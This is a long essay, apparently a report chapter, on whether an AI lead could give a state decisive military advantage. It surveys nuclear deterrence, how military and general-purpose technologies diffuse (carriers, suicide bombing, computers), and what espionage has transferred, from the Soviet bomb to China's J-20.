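Fearon argues that turning even a brilliant idea for a weapon into a real one takes factories, production processes and countless small decisions, and that an army must then make thousands more decisions before it can use the weapon well. The people making these decisions have different goals and know things that others don't, and better AI cannot simply remove those differences by calculation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that military strength depends largely on having many of the most important weapons, and that robotics has progressed more slowly than the rest of AI.

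Aschenbrenner concedes that there are "many frictions that could slow things down", but expects AI to solve robotics and robots to build more robot factories. Economic growth might then reach tens of percent a year, and within a decade the leader's economy would be far larger than that of any country that had stayed behind.

That would be an enormous change, but it would give little advantage to a state whose lead is only a few months. Suppose two economies start out equal and both switch to growing at 30 percent a year, one six months before the other. The first ends up about 14 percent larger. Even if both doubled every year, the first would be only about 41 percent larger. To reach ten times its rival's output, the leader would need to keep growing for years while the rival did not.

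Software is the exception because a state can copy it at once and use it without building anything, so the most plausible quick attack is a cyberattack. Aschenbrenner suggests that superhuman hacking alone might shut down an enemy's armed forces. Hendrycks and colleagues list a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure among the weapons that would leave that country's nuclear deterrent intact.

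### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

Fearon's chapter, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", is mainly about nuclear deterrence. Before 1945, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. With nuclear weapons, even the losing side can destroy cities. Fearon compares older conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. AI could make a state much stronger militarily without changing how nuclear crises work. To escape the threat of retaliation, the state would have to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before launch or intercept nearly all of them in flight.

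A disarming attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile missile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at about the same time. Each task involves many steps that can fail, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. If there were 100 targets and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, it would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 percent per target, there would still be about a one in ten chance that at least one target survived.

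The defender can also make the task harder by building decoys and keeping some of its bombers in the air. Fearon reports a suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, the nuclear powers could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them. He also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from all the necessary sensors may be too hard a computation for any machine. A state can protect against hacking by disconnecting its nuclear systems from outside networks and sending orders using printed tables of random codes. The effects of a successful attack on communications would be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with bombs or overthrow the government.

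Missile defence looks even less promising. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, "99%" of which were intercepted. If those missiles had been nuclear, three would have got through. The attacker could also use missiles that change course in flight, or avoid missiles altogether. Fearon notes that Russia, apparently worried about American missile defences, has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. He adds that if smugglers can bring huge quantities of drugs into a country, agents might bring in small nuclear bombs and hide them in cities.

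Fearon thinks AI would affect the nuclear balance. If it made a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, states would respond with new weapons and higher alert levels, which are costly and dangerous in themselves. An attacker that could disable an enemy's military communications might also gain a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a while.

Fearon's argument is weakest on timing. A country needs years to build new submarines, and the attack Aschenbrenner describes could come within months of a breakthrough. But decoys, printed codes and bombers on alert take much less time, and a worried government can prepare them before anyone has superintelligence. Fearon's conclusion also applies only to states that look after their nuclear forces well. A country with a few missiles in known places would be much easier to disarm.

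### Reasoning about something smarter than us

All of this assumes that people can work out what a superintelligence could and could not do, which Rendall and colleagues doubt. They write that speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas "pondering how they might be defeated by human beings". Gorillas would not think of rifles, and people might likewise fail to foresee the means a superintelligence would use.

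Fearon anticipates this reply and compares it to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI hacks the nuclear command system, the defender can disconnect the system. Fearon has no answer if AI then brainwashes the officers who run it, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would still be among the five biggest problems. He does offer a few limits that should hold for any intelligence. It cannot break the laws of physics, or predict an attack's route if the general chooses it by tossing a coin in private. It also cannot reliably forecast events that depend on vast numbers of small interactions, such as whether two countries will be at war in a given year.

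These limits rule out perfect prediction, but not a new kind of sensor or weapon. Rendall and colleagues are right that a list of known countermeasures cannot prove that deterrence would survive, but the same uncertainty about new technology makes it hard to know that an attack would succeed. A government considering a first strike would have to rely on its AI's untestable prediction that every enemy weapon would fail, and would lose cities if the prediction was wrong. Fearon also argues that if AI could confer godlike powers, racing to get them first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

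### Keeping rivals from catching up

Some leads last for decades without the leader attacking its rivals. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the extreme ultraviolet machines that make the most advanced chips. Rivals have lacked the necessary industrial capacity, capital and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. But neither lead has let anyone dominate the world. If a rival catches up with a state that has a decisive advantage, that state can lose its dominance altogether, not just its lead in one industry.

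For this reason, Arbel and Tokson argue that a state can win a lasting victory in a military AI race only by permanently disabling its competitor. It could conquer the competitor, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten annihilation so credibly that the competitor submits permanently.

Conquering a nuclear power would require disarming it first, with all the difficulties Fearon describes. A threat would avoid the fighting, but threats by nuclear-armed states have a poor record of making others give things up, and permanent submission is about the largest demand one state can make of another. That record comes from cases where carrying out the threat would have had serious consequences for the state making it. A threat would be more credible from a state that could destroy its rival without suffering retaliation.

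Destroying a country's ability to do AI research would take more than bombing its data centres. Its scientists would still know how to build AI, so Arbel and Tokson expect that the leader would need "widespread destruction and continual monitoring". The monitoring would get harder over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and chips will at some point let developers go beyond today's frontier without big data centres. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enormous buildings, but they would eventually have to search for much smaller ones in every country able to build advanced AI, including the leader's allies.

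Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal to avoid a war. The deal would need inspections, since a government that signed only because it was losing would have a strong reason to resume the race in secret.

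## Diffusion and adoption: who profits from a new technology

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first developer to other users, at home or abroad. A leading country's technology spreads when the country can neither conquer its rivals nor police their research. The country that gains most from a technology is often not the one that invented it.

### Inventing a technology, having it and using it well

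By the middle of the nineteenth century, every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph. The Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move troops quickly, and other armies then reorganised to do the same. The political scientist Michael Horowitz gives this as an example of how little access alone can be worth in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). In 1940 Germany, France and Britain all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had a better method of using them together.

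A state that buys a technology can make better use of it than the state that invented it. The leader's advantage in capability shrinks as the technology spreads to other states. Any of these states can then take the lead in deployment, even over the inventor, if the technology spreads widely among its own companies and army units.

### Adoption-capacity theory

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz tries to explain why some military innovations spread quickly and others hardly at all. He defines a major innovation as a new way of fighting, not just a new machine. According to his adoption-capacity theory, an innovation's spread depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires, and on which states can manage both.

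Horowitz calls the money a technology requires its "financial intensity". This depends mostly on unit cost and is lower if the technology also has civilian uses. "Organisational capital" is a military's ability to change its doctrine, training and careers. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, Horowitz judges it by how broadly a military defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments, and how recently the country changed its regime or lost a major war. A recent defeat counts in a military's favour because old and successful organisations tend to become rigid.

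| | Little reorganisation needed | Much reorganisation needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Expensive** | Rich states adopt it and pull further ahead of the rest. Example: nuclear weapons. | Few states follow, and slowly, so the first to master it can lead for a long time. Example: aircraft carriers. |
| **Cheap** | It spreads fast, and great powers lose some of their advantage. | Flexible newcomers gain on established forces. Example: suicide bombing. |

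Horowitz puts the battleship in the middle on both scales. States that cannot or do not want to adopt an innovation have other options. According to Albert Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, most countries answered the carrier with submarines and anti-ship missiles, and many that could have built nuclear weapons relied on an alliance with the United States instead.

Horowitz's theory explains whether a state can adopt an innovation better than whether it wants to. The *Book Review* points out that North Korea built nuclear weapons despite being one of the poorest countries in the world. The review also criticises Horowitz for defining organisational capital so loosely that the reasoning can become circular, with a military judged able to adopt an innovation because it did. Avoiding this requires showing what made the military flexible before it adopted the innovation.

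### The aircraft carrier

In 1918 the Royal Navy had the first true aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy was also the world's best at fighting with battleships, and it wanted aircraft mainly to see where the battleships' shells landed. The American and Japanese navies came to treat the carrier as a floating airfield whose planes could attack ships far beyond the range of any gun.

One cause of the British failure was the 1918 merger of the army and naval air services into the Royal Air Force. Van Tol (1997) explains in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* that the naval pilots who had experimented with attacks from carriers moved to the new service, where promotion depended on believing in strategic bombing. The air force also opposed putting more aircraft on carriers, because they would have come out of its own share. Meanwhile, the navy could not afford to replace its early carriers,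 so it designed aircraft and tactics to suit these outdated ships.

The US Navy kept its own pilots and set up a Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921. Admiral William Moffett ran the bureau for twelve years, long enough to protect younger officers with unusual ideas. A 1925 law required carrier captains to be aviators, so an ambitious officer could fly without ruining his career. War games at the Naval War College suggested that a carrier's power depended on how many planes it could get into the air at once. Joseph Reeves, who had headed the college's tactics department, then went to the experimental carrier USS *Langley* and found ways to launch and land more of them. The college used data from the fleet's exercises to update the rules of its games.

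The Americans were also lucky. Without the naval treaties of the 1920s, van Tol notes, the navy would have completed the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* as battle cruisers rather than carriers.

Jones (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, shows that even the American navy was slow to accept what its exercises suggested. In a 1929 exercise, the carrier *Saratoga* made a successful surprise attack on the Panama Canal, but the official reports focused on operational shortcomings. Ten years later, Admiral Ernest King was still warning against using carriers for sustained attacks. Japan entered the war with better carrier aircraft and more experienced pilots.

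The United States then learned faster than Japan. After heavy losses around Guadalcanal in late 1942, American commanders wrote common procedures that let carriers from different groups fight together without special training. Japan trained too few pilots to replace those it lost, and its doctrine changed little. According to the Association for Asian Studies' *Passing the Baton*, the American carrier fleet was larger than all others combined by the summer of 1945.

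American shipyards deserve much of the credit for that, and because the bigger economy won the war, it is hard to separate the effect of good organisation from that of industrial output. But output doesn't explain why Britain had lost its lead by the 1930s, before American industry mobilised. Money was also not the only obstacle for later navies. Horowitz notes that the Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

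### A disputed statistical test

Horowitz also tested his theory statistically on the spread of suicide bombing. The tactic costs little, but an organisation has to find people willing to kill themselves and then loses them. He studied 233 terrorist groups, 41 of which had adopted the tactic, and found that younger groups, which he took to be more flexible, were more likely to adopt it.

Gilli and Gilli argued in *The spread of military innovations* that the case does not support the theory once one corrects problems in Horowitz's method. Horowitz had calculated each group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, even if the group had long since disappeared, so a group that formed in 1983 and lasted one year counted as 23 years old. His measure depended only on when a group began, and 18 of the 41 adopters began after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those groups may have been more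 flexible than older ones, or they may have formed to imitate al-Qaeda.

Gilli and Gilli also objected that Horowitz treated groups that did not want to use suicide bombing as if they were unable to. They measured a group's incentive by the number of armoured vehicles its enemy had per hundred soldiers, reasoning that suicide attacks are a way to reach well-defended targets. When they added this to the analysis, the effect of age was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models. They thought a group's size was a better sign of rigidity than its age, and they took Horowitz's theory to predict that larger groups would be less likely to adopt the tactic. Larger groups were no less likely to adopt it, and sometimes more likely.

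Horowitz replied that they had misunderstood him. He wrote that the theory's main prediction is that groups founded before suicide bombing appeared in 1981 should be less likely to adopt it than later groups. He ran new tests with a different measure of age. He also called armoured vehicles a poor guide to incentives, because suicide bombers usually attack fixed targets such as police stations. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, answered that about three quarters of suicide attacks hit well-protected military or political targets. They also pointed out that groups founded later had seen more suicide attacks and so had more examples to copy.

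The critics are right that a group's founding year cannot show whether it is flexible or imitative. They do not reject the whole theory, though, and in other work they found that organisational problems slow the spread of drone warfare. The theory remains plausible, but it depends on a handful of historical cases.

### General-purpose technologies and the rise of great powers

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a country gains more by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy than by dominating a new, fast-growing industry such as textiles or chemicals. Many scholars have thought that countries rise through such dominance, collecting the profits of a near-monopoly while others catch up. Spreading a technology through a whole economy takes decades, so a country that starts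 late can still overtake the inventor.

Suppose a technology raises a country's output by 40 percent once every industry uses it. The country that invents it starts at once and spreads it through its economy at a steady rate over 40 years. A rival starts five years later but takes only 20 years, also at a steady rate. The rival catches up in year ten. By year 25 its output has risen by the full 40 percent, while the inventing country's has risen by 25 percent.

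According to Ding, how fast a technology spreads depends largely on "skill infrastructure", the education and training that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers. A few brilliant inventors cannot fit the technology to every factory and office.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) summarises Ding's evidence from three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain mechanised many industries, helped by a large class of mechanics and engineers, some of whom learned at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes. This case alone cannot settle the argument, because Britain also dominated the new industries of the time.

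The other two cases distinguish the theories better. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the leading chemical industry and celebrated scientists. But the United States overtook Britain, which Ding credits to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American manufacturing. A century later, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics. If control of leading industries determined which country became the leading economy, Japan should have overtaken the United States. Its output per person reached about 85 percent of the American level in the early 1990s, but American businesses, including those in services, adopted computers more widely. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow had remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but American productivity surged in the 1990s.

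Ding told ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, that he is not offering a complete explanation of why Britain became a great power. He asks how, if technology drove Britain's rise, it raised the country's productivity.

### What would count against Ding's theory

Ding's theory would be weakened if a country took the lead in productivity by monopolising one or two industries while using the general-purpose technology less than its rivals, or if a country spread the technology fastest and still fell behind. It would also be weakened if most of the gains from a technology arrived within a few years of its invention, before it could have spread far.

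Japan is Ding's best case, but there are other explanations for what happened there. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, David Kang argues that Japan had too few people to match the American economy and was unwilling to make economic reforms. Kang puts Japan's population at about a third of America's, but it was closer to half, as Ding replies, so Japan would have needed about twice America's output per person to match its total. Ding wants to measure power by size and efficiency together, and he says that by this standard Japan came closer than China has so far. Japan's total output reached 71 percent of America's, compared with about 65 percent for China today. This shows that Japan was a serious challenger, but not that slow adoption of computers caused it to fall back. Japan also had a banking crisis in the 1990s.

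Daniel Drezner's main objection is that nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose, and that a government that invests in spreading one may wait a generation for the reward. He also finds the theory "devoid of politics" because it overlooks the people who lose from new technology and will resist it. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask which institutions spread skills well, and how one could recognise them without already knowing the outcome. Horowitz's theory has the same circularity. Ding accepts that these institutions have changed in form, from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but says that their function has stayed the same. He suggests that decentralised systems may adapt better to new demands for skills, but leaves the question open.

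Wei and Solingen also think he pays too little attention to other countries. A firm cannot adopt a technology that depends on foreign chips or software if it cannot buy them, however well trained its engineers are.

### Will military AI spread or stay exclusive?

In 2018, Horowitz applied his theory to AI, which then mostly meant narrow systems that recognised images or played board games. He thought AI was more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon, and described the conditions under which its military uses would spread quickly or stay with a few states.

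Horowitz expected AI to diffuse quickly if companies did most of the development and armed forces could use much the same technology. The first condition has clearly been met, as private investment now far exceeds government spending on AI research. He also thought open publication would speed diffusion, but this has held only in part. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret, although other developers publish open-weight models.

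If computing were so expensive that companies in most countries could not afford to train advanced systems, Horowitz wrote, AI would reach those countries only through trade, agreements between governments or espionage. This condition has held for the most capable models, since American and Chinese firms control most of the world's AI compute. Horowitz also assumed that running a trained system would take far less computing power than training it. That is still true of a program that recognises tanks in photographs, but AI agents that work on a task for hours can use a great deal of computing power.

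His last condition concerned uses with no civilian equivalent, such as software that coordinates a whole battle. Military systems may also need protection from jamming and deception that commercial ones don't need. If the most valuable applications were of this kind, rivals would struggle to copy them. Armed forces keep the performance of such systems secret, so outsiders can't tell whether this is the case. The conditions that can be checked suggest that many militaries will have access to capable AI, but only a few countries will be able to train the best systems.

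A military with access to a new technology may still fail to use it well, and Horowitz thought this risk was greatest for the strongest military, that of the United States. The Pentagon had found it easy to start Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, because the project threatened nobody's status. It had more trouble with the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from a carrier and land on it autonomously. Instead of an armed successor, the US Navy chose to buy a refuelling drone to support its piloted aircraft. This looks a little like the Royal Navy's use of planes to support its battleships.

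### How widely the United States and China use AI

Official figures do not allow a direct comparison of AI use in the United States and China. According to the US Census Bureau's business survey, just under 10 percent of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services in August 2025, up from about 4 percent two years earlier. That same month, China's State Council set a target of more than 70 percent "penetration" for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, but this does not measure current use, and "penetration" could mean many things. The American figure also gives little indication of how extensively firms use AI, because a firm where one employee drafts adverts with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI.

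Evidence on military adoption is more limited. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform offering commercial AI models, at first Google's Gemini, to about three million military and civilian staff. That figure counts people with access and doesn't measure how many units have changed the way they plan or fight. China's armed forces publish nothing comparable.

Experts disagree about which country is ahead in adoption. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023), testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, described China as "far from being a science and technology superpower" when judged on its capacity to spread technology as well as invent it. Ding's book points to China's weaknesses in software engineering and in companies' use of digital technology. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that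 China may already be years ahead in deployment, with AI in its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals.

Ding's assessment and the Stimson Center's could both be right, since they cover different parts of the economy. An article from Harvard D3 describes the American approach as using AI mainly for mental work, and the Chinese approach as putting it into physical production. Under Ding's theory, the advantage would go to whichever country first did both. But his assessment dates from before AI agents became widely useful, and the Stimson Center's is about where China has installed AI, which may not be where AI has raised productivity.

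These theories weaken the idea of a single race to AGI. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes the competition as a "diffusion marathon" and recommends a national strategy to match. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the United States and China, including separate ones to bring AI into the economy and into national security agencies. A country could build the best model and still lose both of these adoption races.

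### AI that does its own integration

Horowitz and Ding both assume that it takes people to fit a new technology into an organisation. Engineers had to redesign factories around the electric motor, and training enough of them took decades. AI may not depend on people in this way, and Wei and Solingen ask whether it might replace workers so fast that it spreads mainly through its own replication.

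An AI agent can read a company's old software, write the code to connect it to a new system, test the result and answer the staff's questions. Once it can do this for one hospital, the developer can run a thousand copies for a thousand hospitals. A country could then rent the skill infrastructure that Ding thinks it must spend a generation building. China's shortage of software engineers and America's advantage in them would matter less, and compute would limit how many agents each country could use.

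This is the most serious objection to applying either theory to AI, and AI already does much of the programming at the companies that develop it. But an AI company can adopt AI more easily than almost any other organization, because its product is software and its staff want to use the tools. A hospital has to decide who is responsible when the system gets a diagnosis wrong, and a factory may need new machinery before AI can run it.

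The objection weakens Ding's theory more than Horowitz's. The Royal Navy fell behind because another service controlled its aircraft and its officers had little to gain by becoming pilots, not because it lacked engineers. An AI adviser might have told the admirals what a carrier was for, but American admirals had good evidence of that from their own exercises in 1929 and still hesitated. New companies with nothing to reorganise can displace old ones that refuse to change, but no start-up can replace an army, so a military may not change until it starts losing battles.

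If AI did remove most of the delay in spreading a new technology, short leads would become more valuable. A six-month head start matters little when a technology takes 30 years to spread through an economy. If it took two years, the same head start would be a quarter of that time, and the leader could for a while be much more productive than its rival.

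## What espionage can and cannot transfer

A country that is behind can wait for a technology to spread, or it can try to steal it. Technological espionage means secretly obtaining technical information that its owner wants to protect. In reverse engineering, engineers take apart a finished product, which they may have bought legally, to work out how to make it. A country can also hire people with the skills it needs or read what others publish. Governments tend to combine these methods. Soviet physicists had both their spies' reports and a Russian translation of the Smyth Report, which the US government published in August 1945 to explain how it had built the atomic bomb.

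### What a spy can carry

A rival that wants a technology may lack any of five things, and spies are much better at supplying some of them than others.

| What the rival lacks | Example | What a spy can do |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge that it works | An atomic bomb is possible | Report it in a sentence, though the first use tells everyone |
| A design | The dimensions of a bomb | Carry it, but the rival still has to build the thing |
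| A finished artefact | A microchip or a trained AI model | Carry it, if it is small or fits in a file |
| Tacit knowledge | An engineer's sense of which part will be hard to make | Bring little of it, unless the engineer comes too |
| Industrial capacity | Mines, reactors, chip factories | Bring none of it, though stolen plans may help in building it |

A stolen artefact is worth most if its new owner can make more of it. In the sixth century, two monks smuggled silkworm eggs from China into the Byzantine Empire, probably inside bamboo canes. According to *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), this helped break China's monopoly on silk production. Most machines can't reproduce as silkworms do, and they need people who understand them, so American industrial spies in Britain around 1800 looked for skilled workers as well as new machines.

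Even the original maker can lose tacit knowledge. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, give the example of Fogbank, a secret material in American nuclear warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s, kept few records, and let most of the people who knew the process retire or leave. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million, partly because the material depended on an impurity in one of the original ingredients. The people who first made Fogbank had not known this, so no spy could have learned it from them.

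### The Soviet atomic bomb

Historians have identified four Soviet spies at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the American atomic bomb. *Oscar Seborer*, by the laboratory's historian Alan Carr (2020), compares what they could have known. David Greenglass was a machinist and Oscar Seborer worked on electronics, and the laboratory let such staff see only what their jobs required. Klaus Fuchs was a senior theoretical physicist who attended meetings across the laboratory. He had also helped design a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Carr considers him by far the most damaging of the four.

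The most valuable thing Fuchs passed on was a description of implosion, the method behind the Nagasaki bomb. Explosives around a ball of plutonium go off at the same instant and squeeze it until a chain reaction runs through it. The squeeze has to be almost perfectly even, or the bomb fails. In June 1945, a month before the first American test, Fuchs gave his courier, Harry Gold, the bomb's materials and dimensions. Theodore Hall, another physicist, had separately described implosion to the Soviet Union. Neither man knew that the other was spying, so Soviet scientists could compare two independent accounts.

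According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Why spy?* (2015), the spies' reports gave the Soviet Union a reasonably complete understanding of how implosion was meant to work. Soviet scientists did not entirely trust the reports, which might have been a trick or contained honest mistakes, so they redid all the work themselves. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the project, used the reports to set questions for his colleagues, most of whom did not know where the questions came from. When their answer agreed with the stolen figure, he could be more confident in both. Soviet designers had ideas for a lighter and more powerful bomb, but the project built the American design first because it had already worked. The project tested a bomb of its own design in 1951.

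Espionage gave the Soviet Union a good description of the bomb about four years before it had enough plutonium to build one. In 1945 the country had very little uranium, from which reactors make plutonium. It took about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide from Germany that year, and the bomb's chief designer, Yuli Khariton, recalled Kurchatov saying that this saved about a year in building the first production reactor. The reactor started up in the Urals in June 1948 and took until the summer of 1949 to make enough plutonium for one bomb. Wellerstein points out that producing such material is most of the work of making a nuclear weapon. The spies had sent some information about the production processes, but Soviet scientists had to work out most of them alone.

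Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, and in 1951 a committee of the US Congress put the figure at 18 months or more. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is very hard to estimate, because Soviet scientists repeated the work anyway. Another reason to doubt the estimates is that a shortcut in designing the bomb saves no time if the designers would have finished before the plutonium was ready. Espionage could bring the test forward only by also speeding up plutonium production, or by preventing mistakes that would have delayed the whole project. Khariton was sure that it had helped, and wrote after the Cold War that "the whole Soviet people should be deeply grateful to Klaus Fuchs".

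On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the CIA still thought that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. Its main forecast was almost four years out. If spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years, that would account for at most about half of the error, and the country would probably have had a bomb by the end of 1951 without it. The CIA had also underestimated how quickly the Soviet Union could find uranium and build an industry to process it.

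### A stolen design that did not work

Fuchs also passed on Los Alamos's 1946 ideas about the hydrogen bomb, which were wrong. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) draws on a once-secret history by Hans Bethe, who had led the laboratory's theoretical division during the war. Edward Teller had planned to use an atomic bomb to heat part of a cylinder of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and expected fusion to spread through the rest. Calculations in 1950 showed that starting the reaction would take enormous amounts of tritium, a rarer and very costly form of hydrogen, and that the reaction would probably die out anyway. Bethe wrote that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information "must have led to the same failure".

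In 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Teller found a method that worked, which was to compress the deuterium with the energy of an atomic bomb. Hirsch and Mathews argue that the Soviet Union may have learned this from the American test of November 1952, because the mix of isotopes in the fallout shows that the fuel was under enormous pressure when it burned. They found that British scientists had learned the method this way from a Soviet test in 1955. There is less evidence that Soviet scientists did the same. Bethe thought they would have needed about three years to analyse the debris and build a bomb. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that a chemist had absent-mindedly poured their sample of the debris down the drain.

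### East German spies and West German productivity

No one can observe how the Soviet project would have gone without its spies. East Germany offers better evidence because a database of what its foreign intelligence service collected survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. Between 1970 and 1989, informants abroad supplied the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, with 189,725 pieces of information. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords on each piece to match it to one or more industries. They calculated each industry's total factor productivity, its output from a given amount of labour and capital, in East and West Germany. They tested whether the productivity gap narrowed more in industries about which the spies had recently sent more information, after allowing for research activity and for how far behind each industry had started.

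Glitz and Meyersson ran two further tests to address the possibility that the Stasi spied most on industries that East Germany was about to improve anyway. In one, they used only information from informants who were already active at the start of the period, whom the Stasi could not have recruited to serve later plans. In the other, they looked at what happened after informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both tests gave somewhat larger effects than the main analysis. Stolen information also had no effect on the productivity gap between West Germany and other developed countries, as one would expect if only East Germany was using it.

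Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that without espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. If it was 40 percent of the West German level, for example, it would have been about 35 percent without the spies. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Their 2017 working paper estimated a considerably smaller effect. It found that the average productivity gap, 189 percent in 1989, would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage.

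A few high-quality items produced most of the benefit, and gains were larger in industries that were already close to the West German level. That makes sense if engineers need to understand most of a technology before they can use a missing piece of it. Electronics was much further behind than average, but it gained a great deal because the Stasi had a department devoted to it and stole so much. The working paper put the 1989 gap in electronics at 416 percent and estimated that it would have been 562 percent without espionage.

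East German companies also did less research of their own when they could rely on stolen results. The historian Kristie Macrakis had concluded from the Stasi's files that its technical espionage ultimately failed, because scientific progress needs an openness that spying does not allow. Glitz and Meyersson agree that it harmed research but think the programme as a whole succeeded. They are right if success means slowing a decline. But after twenty years of stealing, East Germany was still far behind and less able to catch up by itself.

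### Dreadnoughts and stealth fighters

Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that stealing weapon designs is much less useful than it once was because weapons have become more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code and the F-35 runs on 5.6 million. Each new part can interfere with many others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

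According to Gilli and Gilli, this makes imitation harder for two reasons. First, an imitator needs laboratories, test facilities and experienced workers before it can use a stolen design, and it can no longer borrow them from civilian industry. Car makers could switch to building aircraft engines in the First World War, but no commercial company today has machine tools as precise as those for military jet engines. During the Cold War, an American spy ring helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

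The second reason is that much of the knowledge is now tacit, and no single person has it all. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35. If one of them defected, they would take with them only a fraction of the knowledge needed to build the plane. Fuchs could pass on much more, because in 1945 a good theoretical physicist could still understand how the whole bomb worked.

They test the argument on two cases. When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, Germany had been building its own warships for little more than ten years. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy, worried about the cost of bigger ships. The navy ignored reports about the new design and obstructed German research on the turbines they needed. Germany nevertheless matched the *Dreadnought* within three to five years, and German armour was better than Britain's. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent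 of British shells and 2.3 percent of German ones hit their targets. Hit rates also depend on the weather and the crews, but these figures give no sign that the German ships were technically inferior.

China tried to match the American F-22 stealth fighter under conditions that should have made copying easier. Its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth fighters. It also obtained the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, hired engineers from Western companies, and learned from Russia how to assemble modern jets. China's stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about twenty years after work began. The F-22 had also taken about twenty years, so China saved little time. The J-20 had older and weaker engines than its designers wanted, and features that made it easier to detect. Gilli and Gilli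 cite cost estimates of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22.

That comparison leaves out how far behind China was. It started with experience of Soviet aircraft from the 1950s and 1960s, while the United States had already built several generations of advanced fighters and the first stealth planes. Without the stolen data, China might have needed thirty years. Unlike the East German study, the J-20 case provides no way to estimate what would have happened without espionage.

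Horowitz had suggested that military technology might become "lootable" as it came to rely more on commercial products. Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues continued the debate with the Gillis in *Correspondence* (2019), published in the same journal as the Gillis' article. In Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, the main obstacles are money and reorganisation, and the Gillis criticise him for treating the hardware itself as easy to copy. A state can have trouble both copying the hardware and finding the money and reorganising to use it.

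The political scientist Robert Farley raised other objections in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). He doubts that the *Dreadnought* is a fair comparison with stealth, because the ship mainly combined existing technologies, and Japan and the United States had thought of an all-big-gun ship first. He suggests that a better modern equivalent is precision-guided weapons, which China has apparently mastered more easily than stealth. Many countries can also build cruise and ballistic missiles, and whether they do is largely a matter of choice. He adds that the arms trade may spread technology better than hacking does, because the seller helps the buyer.

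The Gillis replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that an advanced fighter has to be almost perfect, because even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine plane. This defends their claim about fighters well, but Farley's examples limit how far the argument applies. A country that cannot copy its rival's best aircraft may still be able to build enough missiles to destroy them on the ground.

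### China's newer aircraft

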